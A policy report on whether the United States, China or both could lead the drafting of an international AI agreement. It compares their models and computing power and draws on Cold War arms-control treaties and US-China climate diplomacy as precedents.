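# Could the United States or China Lead the Drafting of an International AI Agreement, Alone or Together?

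## What drafting an AI agreement involves, and why these two states are candidates

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a written text in which governments promise one another to do, or not do, certain things with the technology. They might promise to test powerful models before release, to report serious accidents, or to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Somebody has to write the first version. The United States and China are the obvious candidates because their companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They are also each other's main rival in the field, and each has reason to suspect that the other would write rules in its own favour.

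The question here is whether the United States, China, or the two together could credibly draft an international AI agreement, not what an ideal agreement would contain. These questions are separate because a government can write a wise treaty that nobody trusts it to keep, while a treaty with little substance can hold because the right states wrote it.

### From first draft to binding text

Most large agreements pass through the same stages. A government, a group of governments or an international secretariat writes a draft. The draft then goes to a forum, which may be a standing body such as the United Nations, a conference convened for the purpose, or bilateral talks. Delegations revise it line by line, usually putting disputed wording in square brackets. Once they have resolved the disputes, the forum adopts the text, which fixes its wording. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law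 of Treaties, adoption normally requires the consent of every state that took part in the drafting. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless they choose a different rule. Many forums still require consensus, which gives each participant close to a veto.

Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state. States then sign it, and for most important treaties, signing only shows that a government intends to join. In the meantime, the government must not defeat the treaty's purpose. A state takes on the full obligations when it ratifies, after getting any approval its constitution requires. The treaty enters into force when enough states, or particular states, have ratified it. Requiring particular states to ratify can block a treaty. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United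 States and China, and it is still not in force because neither has ratified it.

A lead drafter is the state that writes the text from which the others negotiate and then steers its revision. This is an advantage because the drafter decides what the agreement covers, how it defines its terms and what it leaves out, and those choices stand unless another delegation uses time and goodwill to change them. Definitions would matter a great deal for AI, since two drafts with the same title and the same preamble about safety could restrict different countries' companies. A draft that regulated models by the amount of computing power used to train them would first affect American companies, which have most of that power. A draft that restricted the release of models for anyone to download would affect Chinese companies most.

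The drafter of an agreement cannot make other states sign it. Austria wrote the first drafts of the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines. The United States came to the final negotiations in Oslo wanting changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. It did not get the exception and stayed out of the convention, as did China and Russia. Most of the world's governments joined, but the convention does not bind three of the largest military powers.

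The kind of instrument also matters. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, even if it is called a "convention", "protocol" or "charter". A political declaration is a published statement of intent that is not legally binding. Governments can finish one in weeks without ratification, and can abandon it about as easily. A founding agreement is a treaty whose main product is an organization with members, a budget and voting rules, such as the agreement that created the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. States can join such an organization without accepting any limit on the models they build, so a state's success in drafting the charter is weak evidence that it could draft limits.

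There are three options for who drafts the agreement. First, one superpower could lead the drafting and try to bring the other in. Second, Washington and Beijing could produce a joint draft, either as one text or as two identical texts that they put forward together. They could settle it privately and then open it to other states or take it to a wider forum. This is the bilateral-first route, and to multilateralize the text is to have many states negotiate, sign or join what the two have agreed. The two governments could try this in the talks on AI that they agreed to hold in September 2026, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence" Dialogue (the SI Dialogue). Third, others could draft the agreement, such as a group of middle-sized powers or a UN body, and then ask both superpowers to accept it. The landmine convention was drafted this way, and neither the United States nor China has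 joined it.

### Four tests for a drafter

Four tests help to judge a would-be drafter.

- Capacity: does the state control enough of the technology for its promise to matter? A country without a single large data center can swear never to train a dangerous model, and nothing changes.
- Commitment: can the government bind itself and its successors? A president who orders safety testing by decree leaves the next president free to cancel it in an afternoon.
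- Consistency: has the state held its position long enough for others to believe it? A government that demanded binding rules last year and denounces them this year will struggle to persuade anyone that its new draft will outlast the mood behind it.
- Acceptance: will other states negotiate from this text? A draft that restricts only the kinds of model its author's companies do not make will find few takers.

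A state can do well on one test and badly on another, and sometimes doing well on one makes another harder to pass. When a state controls more of the technology, its promises matter more, but others also have more reason to see its draft as an attempt to lock in a lead. Capacity is the easiest of the four tests to measure, and the figures for late 2026 are fairly good.

### Who makes the leading models

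The highest-scoring publicly available model on December 3, 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, an American model, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A proprietary model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure, so China leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

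Other measures show China further behind. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI's progress and inputs, gives an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests probably deserve more weight, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November 2026, put the American lead at six to nine months for the two countries' laboratories as a whole.

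The gap between Chinese and American models looks larger on some dangerous skills than a few months would suggest. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers tested, among other things, whether Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

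All of these comparisons cover only models that the testers could access. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. An agreement on frontier models would presumably have to cover private models too.

How much of China's position in AI is its own work is disputed. The chairmen's report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case American models. The report is a political document that argues for restrictions, but Wang, who is not promoting legislation, also thinks distillation has helped Chinese engineers stay close. If they are right, China's capacity depends in part on American models continuing to improve and remaining accessible to Chinese developers. The same report also found that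 Chinese open-weight models perform near the frontier and are already widely used across the American economy, so Washington could not dismiss their makers as marginal.

### Who has the computing power

Training and running frontier models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, and the two countries are much further apart in computing power. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries together received the remaining 18 percent, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026).

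The gap is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, reports that the American share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18 percent of the world's total, but many of its chips are weaker models. China's own chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

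Chinese sources give different figures. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported for the state newspaper *Global Times* that Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, put China's share of "global computing capacity" at 21 percent and the American share at 46 percent. Wu expected China's share to reach 30 percent by 2030. He was probably counting computing of every kind, whereas Epoch counts AI chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, predicts an American share of 80 percent by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). The two forecasts are unlikely to both be right if they measure the same thing. Epoch's count is more relevant for frontier models.

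Chip smuggling makes the size of the US lead over China in computing power somewhat less certain, but it does not change who is ahead. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (computing power in units of one Nvidia H100 chip) entered China illegally through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so even the highest smuggling estimate is less than a tenth of that. Smuggled chips still matter a good deal to Chinese laboratories, and they would matter to anyone trying to verify a treaty.

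China's best chance of overtaking the United States within the life of an agreement lies in electricity. According to Wang, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. TIME describes chips as the current bottleneck and says energy could give China an advantage if that bottleneck eases. Whether it eases depends partly on American export controls, which Washington can loosen or tighten. Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

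### What the figures mean for a drafter

The United States passes the capacity test more clearly than any other state, but its government does not own the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use, and that American firms often build data centers abroad. The Chinese chips in these figures also belong to companies based in China rather than directly to the Chinese state. Either government's ability to commit its country's capacity to an agreement therefore depends on its power over its own companies.

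China also matters, though its case is less obvious because it has only a tenth of the new computing power. If American companies accepted a limit and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies could reach the forbidden level within months, or somewhat later if they depend on distilling American models. This weakens any American argument for writing the rules with allies and letting Beijing follow. A model can also do damage without being the best in the world, and nobody can recall it once its parameters are public. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

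An agreement without the United States would leave out even more, namely the leading public models and nearly three-quarters of the new computing power. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and this gives Taiwan and its partners influence over supply. But in Epoch's database of notable models, which Poleg charts by country, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. A treaty among all the other countries could regulate how people within their borders use AI, but it would cover very little frontier training.

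## Treaty history: when rival nuclear powers wrote the text first

The closest precedents for a joint draft by two rivals come from the Cold War. Between 1963 and 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote at least seven arms control texts together, one of them with Britain, while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Five of the seven became treaties in force. The most important of these is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and historians know a good deal about who wrote which parts because negotiators on both sides left accounts.

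### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. The UN General Assembly unanimously called for such a treaty in 1961, in a resolution proposed by Ireland, well before the superpowers agreed on a text. Washington and Moscow submitted rival drafts in August and September 1965 but then could not agree about NATO. The United States was discussing a nuclear force shared with its allies, and according to the US State Department's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, Moscow saw this as a way to give West Germany access to the bomb.

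Private talks broke the deadlock. In the summer of 1966 the American negotiator Adrian Fisher showed a simplified text to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by a former Soviet negotiator, quotes Fisher's instructions to ask for Roshchin's personal opinion and to make clear that it would commit neither government. The text left out the disputed point, transfers of weapons to groups of states, and Fisher had orders not to explain the omission, but Roshchin noticed it. By late August Fisher's superior, William Foster, was telling Washington that no treaty was possible unless it covered groups of states, and by the end of the year the two sides had tentatively agreed on the central bans.

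Washington then had to persuade its own allies. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), a Russian study, describes the American position as an ongoing compromise between what Moscow would accept and what NATO would accept. When the allies sent questions, the United States answered that the treaty would still permit joint nuclear planning in NATO and American-controlled nuclear weapons on allied soil. It passed these answers to Moscow, which did not challenge them, and they do not appear in the treaty.

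On August 24, 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union, the permanent co-chairs of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, each submitted the same draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the committee. The draft had eight articles, but Article III, on inspections, was blank. The treaty would last indefinitely, and the draft mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Any amendment would need the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. The US State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) told American diplomats to present the text around the world and explain that governments outside the committee could send comments to the co-chairs. All suggestions therefore went through the two states that had written the draft.

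Mexico made the first substantial proposals. On September 19 its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed a new article requiring the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, along with stronger wording on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, reconstructs from declassified American cables how the co-chairs responded. The Americans wanted to keep disarmament in the preamble. Roshchin thought an article would do no harm, since the two sides would be "negotiating here for many years" anyway. The co-chairs accepted the article but removed Mexico's phrase "with all speed and perseverance", which the American delegation feared other states could later use to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their promise. They also rejected a "duty" to share nuclear technology.

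Inspections took longer. Moscow insisted that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect West Germany and Italy. Those two countries already had inspectors from Euratom, the nuclear agency of the European Common Market, and did not want others, some of whom might be Soviet citizens. Neither delegation in Geneva had permission to compromise. Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, recalls how he and another American worked out a text anyway with two Soviet colleagues, whom they had come to know on walks in the mountains. The solution was a Soviet suggestion that states could make inspection agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states", which allowed for Euratom without naming it. The Americans reported the result to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. (Foster privately told the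 Secretary of State the truth.)

The co-chairs presented a complete treaty on January 18, 1968. Five days later the British delegate, Fred Mulley, compared it article by article with the August version, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968). The eight articles had become eleven. Besides provisions on inspections and disarmament, the treaty now included an obligation to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy. A conference after 25 years would decide whether the treaty should continue, a change that Mulley accepted although Britain had preferred unlimited duration. The central bans in Articles I and II had not changed.

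Smaller changes followed. Sweden got the word "nuclear", which the co-chairs had omitted, restored before "disarmament", and the phrase "at an early date" added. The joint draft of March 11 included Sweden's amendments and a provision for regular review conferences. The committee could endorse the draft only unanimously, and its members did not all agree. Roshchin had foreseen this months earlier, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, and saw no problem in finding a procedural way to report the text to the General Assembly. At the General Assembly, the two powers revised the draft again on May 31, partly to add a Nigerian proposal that all members "facilitate" the exchange of nuclear equipment and information.

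On June 12, 1968, the UN General Assembly voted 95 to 4, with 21 abstentions, to commend the treaty. The voting record in the Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) is a poor guide to which countries would go without nuclear weapons. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the treaty but never built them. Israel and Pakistan voted in favour but never joined, and both built nuclear weapons. India abstained. Its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had told a Canadian diplomat in April that the treaty merely consolidated the position of the nuclear "haves and have nots", and the concessions Mexico had won did not change her mind.

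The treaty came into force in March 1970. In May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, the duration its drafters had first asked for. Almost every state now belongs to it.

How much the other states won is debatable. A 1968 French document published by the Wilson Center described the concessions as "more apparent than real" and as a pretext for delegations under heavy American and Soviet pressure to vote yes. The cables partly support this view, since both co-chairs said privately that they were accepting the changes to win votes. But the concessions caused the drafters more trouble later, because the disarmament article became a standing grievance against the nuclear powers at review conferences, as the American delegation had feared.

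### The Biological Weapons Convention

Negotiations for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention went much faster. Britain wrote the first draft in July 1969 and limited it to biological weapons. The Soviet Union and its allies answered in September with a draft that also covered chemical weapons. The disagreement lasted a year and a half, until the Soviet bloc gave way on March 30, 1971 and introduced a text covering only biological weapons and toxins.

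The United States had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, so the remaining differences were small. On August 5, 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union again submitted identical drafts in Geneva. Six Soviet allies put their names to the Soviet draft, which differed from the American one only by the word "revised" in its title, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). Some delegates told reporters that this would be the committee's first "true" disarmament measure, because states would have to destroy weapons they already had. NZPA-Reuter's *Germ warfare pact nearer* contrasts it with earlier agreements, which banned things that no nation had yet done.

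Other states had less effect on this text than on the NPT. Non-aligned countries obtained a firmer promise of further talks on chemical weapons. The twelve states that then sponsored a revised draft on September 28 were the two superpowers and their allies, according to *United Nations: Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Bacteriological Weapons* (1971). The General Assembly commended the convention on December 16 by 110 votes to 0, as the Federation of American Scientists records, just over four months after the identical drafts appeared.

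The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The British draft of 1969 would at least have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but the two superpowers dropped that provision.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which it hid inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted only in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention. Other members spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft,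 and members have not added inspections since. The convention had 183 members by 2019, according to a legal note from the United Nations, so the lack of inspections did not keep states from joining and may even have encouraged them.

### Three smaller treaties

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union drafted the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 without other states. Their negotiators initialled it in Moscow on July 25, after ten days of talks, and their foreign ministers signed it on August 5. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground, where inspection would have been hardest to agree on. Other countries could only accept or reject the text. More than a hundred signed within months, probably because the treaty required nothing of states without nuclear weapons and was expected to reduce radioactive fallout.

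The treaty also introduced the use of three depositaries, in Washington, London and Moscow. Most treaties have only one depositary, the government or office that collects signatures and ratifications. With three, a state such as East Germany, which the West did not recognize, could sign in Moscow without forcing anyone else to deal with it. The drafters used the same arrangement again in 1968 and 1972.

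The Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. In early 1969 Moscow proposed banning all military activity there, while Washington wanted to ban only weapons of mass destruction. They settled on something close to the American version and submitted a joint draft on October 7. Other delegations complained about inspection and the rights of coastal states, and the co-chairs revised the text three times before the General Assembly commended it in December 1970, by 104 votes to 2. Neither power gave up much. According to Burr, Foster had told President Johnson's advisers in 1968 that a seabed proposal could "take some pressure off" the United States over a full test ban.

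The identical drafts of August 21, 1975 on environmental modification are the weakest of the successes. They banned the hostile use of techniques such as artificial earthquakes or weather control, but only where the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Mexico objected that this wording would permit hostile uses below that threshold. The co-chairs kept it, and a committee session in 1976 added agreed interpretations of the main terms. The Assembly supported the result by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, a much narrower margin than the earlier texts had received. The treaty came into force in 1978, and fewer than half of the world's states have joined.

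### The texts that failed

The United States had tried to write nuclear rules without Moscow as early as 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baruch had started from a government study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which relied on openness and cooperation between the two powers rather than immediate punishment. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no state could veto them.

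The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed. Its counter-proposal would have banned and destroyed all atomic weapons first, at a time when only the United States had any. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. Even friendly governments found the Americans too rigid. Time's *Atomic Age* reports that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands expressed displeasure, and that by December only Australia and Brazil still supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. Baruch accepted a Canadian amendment that sent the report back for rewording, but kept the rule against vetoes.

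The commission approved his plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (The US Department of Energy's *International Control* dates the vote to December 31, but Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces a reporter's dispatch of the 30th.) The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that the plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and it went no further. The United States had a monopoly on the weapon and the votes of almost every other member, but the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most, preferred to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

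The 1979 proposal to ban radiological weapons failed even though the United States and the Soviet Union had written it together. These weapons would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union had included them in a longer list of possible new weapons in 1977, according to UNIDIR's *New Types and Systems of WMD* (2023). Records of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva show that the two powers jointly presented the "major elements" of a treaty on July 10, 1979. The committee created a working group in March 1980, but the group never agreed on a text.

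The European Leadership Network lists the proposal's scope and definitions among several reasons it failed. Sweden wanted to add a ban on attacks on nuclear power stations, which could spread far more radiation than any radiological weapon. Some non-aligned states objected to a definition that excluded nuclear explosives, because the exclusion might seem to endorse them. No country was known to have radiological weapons, so states felt no urgency. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 then damaged relations between the United States and the Soviet Union.

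The forum had also changed, which may have mattered as much as the text. The General Accounting Office's *United Nations Special Session On Disarmament* describes how a special session of the General Assembly in 1978 set up a new negotiating committee of 40 members. Its chair rotated, and Washington and Moscow no longer collected the amendments or decided which ones to put in the next draft, as they had in 1967.

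The chemical weapons accord of 1990 is harder to classify. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on June 1. Each country would cut its stockpile to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002, with inspections to check the destruction, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The accord never entered into force, because the two governments did not settle the detailed inspection rules. But they had sent the accord to the Geneva conference within days of signing, and SIPRI's *The Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Chemical Warfare Agents* treated it as a clear signal to finish a global ban quickly.

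The conference did so in September 1992. That text, the Chemical Weapons Convention, came mainly from a draft that the conference's members had developed over years, and it entered into force in April 1997. Other states also rejected a plan by Washington and Moscow to keep a small stockpile until all countries capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Washington dropped the idea in May 1991, and the convention requires every member to destroy all its chemical weapons. The superpowers helped by showing that they were willing to disarm, but other states wrote most of the treaty.

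### China as the outsider

China had no part in writing the 1963 test ban or the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it rejected both. It had good reason to suspect the test ban. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes an American telegram from the Moscow talks predicting that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would gather as many signatures as possible to isolate China. China was then about a year away from its first nuclear test and had already warned Moscow not to accept obligations on its behalf.

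On July 31, 1963, the Chinese government denounced the test ban treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", as quoted in *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests*. It made a counter-proposal the same day, calling for the total destruction of nuclear weapons and a conference of the world's heads of government to discuss it, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. China tested its bomb in October 1964. In June 1966 it announced that it would not join the test ban under any circumstances or attend any disarmament conference, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*.

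China's official press called the NPT a fraud too, in June 1968, which is more surprising because the treaty would have favoured China. The drafters defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before January 1, 1967, so China could have joined and kept its arsenal. Beijing objected to two powers deciding such things for everyone else. It also had no seat at the UN, where the government in Taiwan represented China. That government voted for the NPT and had signed the test ban. Beijing's absence also affected the text. In 1967 the American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, told Japan's foreign minister that disarmament was hard to advance while China and France stayed away.

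China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. It joined the NPT in March 1992, almost 24 years after that treaty opened for signature. It has never joined the 1963 test ban, although it stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1980.

By contrast, China took part in the 1990s negotiations on a full test ban from beginning to end, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and signed the treaty on the day it opened in September 1996. Taking part probably made China more willing to sign, but it can't be the full explanation, because China had also finished its own series of tests two months earlier. China still has not ratified the treaty.

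### What separated success from failure

| Text | Drafters | Forum | What other states changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | UN Atomic Energy Commission | Some wording | No treaty |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Three-power talks | Nothing | In force 1963; China and France never joined |
| NPT, 1968 | United States, Soviet Union | Geneva committee, General Assembly | Disarmament, peaceful use, duration, reviews | In force 1970; nearly universal |
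| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | United States, Soviet Union | Geneva committee, General Assembly | Inspection, coastal rights | In force 1972 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union, after a British draft | Geneva committee, General Assembly | Promise of chemical weapons talks | In force 1975; Moscow violated it |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | United States, Soviet Union | Geneva committee, General Assembly | Agreed interpretations | In force 1978; under half of states joined |
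| Radiological weapons, 1979 | United States, Soviet Union | Enlarged Geneva committee | No agreement on scope | No treaty |
| Chemical accord, 1990 | United States, Soviet Union | Bilateral talks | Not open to other states | Never in force; global ban in force 1997 |

These eight cases show that two hostile powers can write a treaty that most of the world accepts, but they are too few to give a success rate. They are also not a fair sample, because the table includes only cases in which somebody finished a text or at least an outline. It leaves out subjects on which Washington and Moscow negotiated for years without producing one, such as the full test ban they discussed in the late 1970s. Seven of the cases involve the same two governments, and five the same Geneva body, so they are far from independent. China was not an author in any of them, and the nearest evidence on China as an author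 comes from climate diplomacy.

Within these limits, the two rivals in all five successes had agreed on the central ban before other states began to amend it. Baruch tried to win over the majority first and never got the Soviet Union to agree.

The successful texts also placed few limits on the powers that drafted them. The NPT mostly restricted other countries, and the test ban left the three powers free to go on testing underground. That was not enough to guarantee success, though, because the radiological proposal would have limited its drafters about as little as an arms control measure can, and it still failed. Other countries had wanted the NPT for years. By 1965 the General Assembly was asking for it by 93 votes to 0, with conditions attached, as Bunn notes. Few governments had been waiting for a ban on radiological weapons.

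The American and Soviet co-chairs helped the NPT a great deal by being willing to compromise on everything except its core, and by controlling the procedure. They could redraft a Mexican article between themselves and return it to Mexico as a concession. When the committee could not agree, they took the text to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough to commend it. A rotating chair and a consensus rule would have made both steps much harder.

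Inspection was the hardest item to negotiate. It held up the NPT for years, and several Euratom countries delayed ratifying until they had settled the details with the IAEA in the 1970s. Leaving inspection out of the Biological Weapons Convention avoided that delay, but Moscow took twenty years to admit that it had been violating the treaty.

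## The US-China precedent: climate agreements

China was an outsider to the Cold War drafts, but it helped shape the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change and did much of that work in private talks with the United States. Between 2013 and 2016 the two governments settled several climate questions bilaterally, and two global agreements followed. This is the closest these two states have come to a bilateral-first route, though it is not a full example because they never wrote a joint draft of the Paris Agreement. They settled their own worst dispute, and other governments then adopted their wording.

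### Twenty years on opposite sides

The dispute was about which countries had to act. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The 1997 Kyoto Protocol applied this principle by setting binding emission targets for developed countries and none for China and other developing countries. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy from 2009 to 2016, says in a 2019 episode of the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast that this was a main reason Kyoto was "dead on arrival" in the United States. Without the United States, and with no targets for China, the protocol covered only about a quarter of the world's emissions.

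Governments tried to replace Kyoto at Copenhagen in December 2009, and the conference went badly, partly because of who was drafting. Denmark, the host, had shown its own draft to forty or fifty countries beforehand. Somebody leaked it in the first days of the conference, which infuriated governments that had never seen it. According to Stern, the other delegations thought it "heretical" for the host to draft anything. On the last day, President Barack Obama walked unannounced into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and within about an hour they had agreed on how outsiders would review developing countries' reports. But the full conference refused to adopt the resulting accord and only took note of it.

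### HFCs: from Sunnylands to Kigali

The next step was much smaller. On June 8, 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed to work with other countries to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. They would use the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty that every country had joined. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013) notes that the United States, Canada and Mexico had been proposing an amendment to the protocol for this purpose for four years. China's support was new. That September the two presidents also agreed to set up a contact group under the protocol to discuss costs, safety and an amendment, according to the White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs*.

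The Montreal Protocol's members adopted the Kigali Amendment on October 15, 2016. *I Beg to Differ* (Biniaz 2017), written by the State Department's lead climate lawyer since 1989, explains its terms. Most developed countries must cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, must freeze them by 2024 and cut them by 80 percent by 2045. India, Pakistan, Iran, the Gulf states and a few others said they could not meet this schedule and got until 2028 to freeze HFCs. Biniaz argues that a single schedule for all developing countries would have been too weak, because it would have had to suit the slowest of them.

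Kigali is probably a better guide than Paris for an AI treaty with real limits, because its numerical limits are binding. The US Senate approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposed the treaty, reported in *Senate Ratifies Anti-Consumer Kigali Amendment* that American makers of air conditioners and refrigerators had lobbied for it for years. The Senate also added an amendment challenging China's status as a developing country.

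### The 2014 announcement

In January 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry asked Stern what the two countries should do next on climate. Someone on Stern's team suggested that they jointly announce their targets for the Paris conference. Stern doubted that China would want to be seen so close to the United States, given China's ties to other developing countries, but Chinese leaders were open to the idea when he and Kerry raised it in February. The talks took about nine months, and nobody leaked them. Stern told the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast that each government had to be comfortable with the other's target before the presidents could appear together. So each country chose its own target but had an informal say in the other's.

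Obama and Xi announced their countries' climate targets in Beijing on November 12, 2014. According to the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014, copy from the Folketing, the Danish parliament), the United States intended to cut its emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended to have its carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030 and to get about 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. The presidents hoped that other countries would announce their own targets, preferably by the first quarter of 2015.

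Chinese emissions could therefore go on rising for about fifteen years while American emissions fell. Stern argues in defence that an economy growing at 9 or 10 percent a year cannot make absolute cuts in emissions, and that slowing their growth can be just as hard. Mitch McConnell, who was about to become Senate majority leader, called the deal an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014).

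### How the wording reached Paris

In the announcement, the two presidents committed themselves to an agreement that reflected common but differentiated responsibilities "in light of different national circumstances". The quoted phrase, which Biniaz wrote, according to Climate Home News, turned out to matter more than either target. It let China keep a principle that developing countries had defended since 1992, while letting the United States argue that a country's duties should grow as it gets richer, whatever list it was on in 1992.

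A month later, negotiators at the UN conference in Lima used the phrase to reach agreement, 33 hours past their deadline. It also appears, with one extra "the", in the preamble and Articles 2 and 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*. In *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, Rajamani, a legal scholar who worked in the UN secretariat's drafting team at Paris, credits the wording to the American and Chinese compromise. Rajamani thinks the wording arguably changed the principle, because responsibilities can now shift as circumstances do.

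The two presidents went further in a joint statement in September 2015. The USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) promises flexible reporting rules for "those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities", and Article 13 of the Paris Agreement uses almost the same words. The presidents also encouraged climate finance from "other countries willing to do so", besides the developed ones, and the Paris Agreement likewise encourages other parties to contribute voluntarily. CSIS's *Key Takeaways from Today’s U.S.-China Climate Announcement* described the statement at the time as an attempt to find "landing zones" for unresolved disputes.

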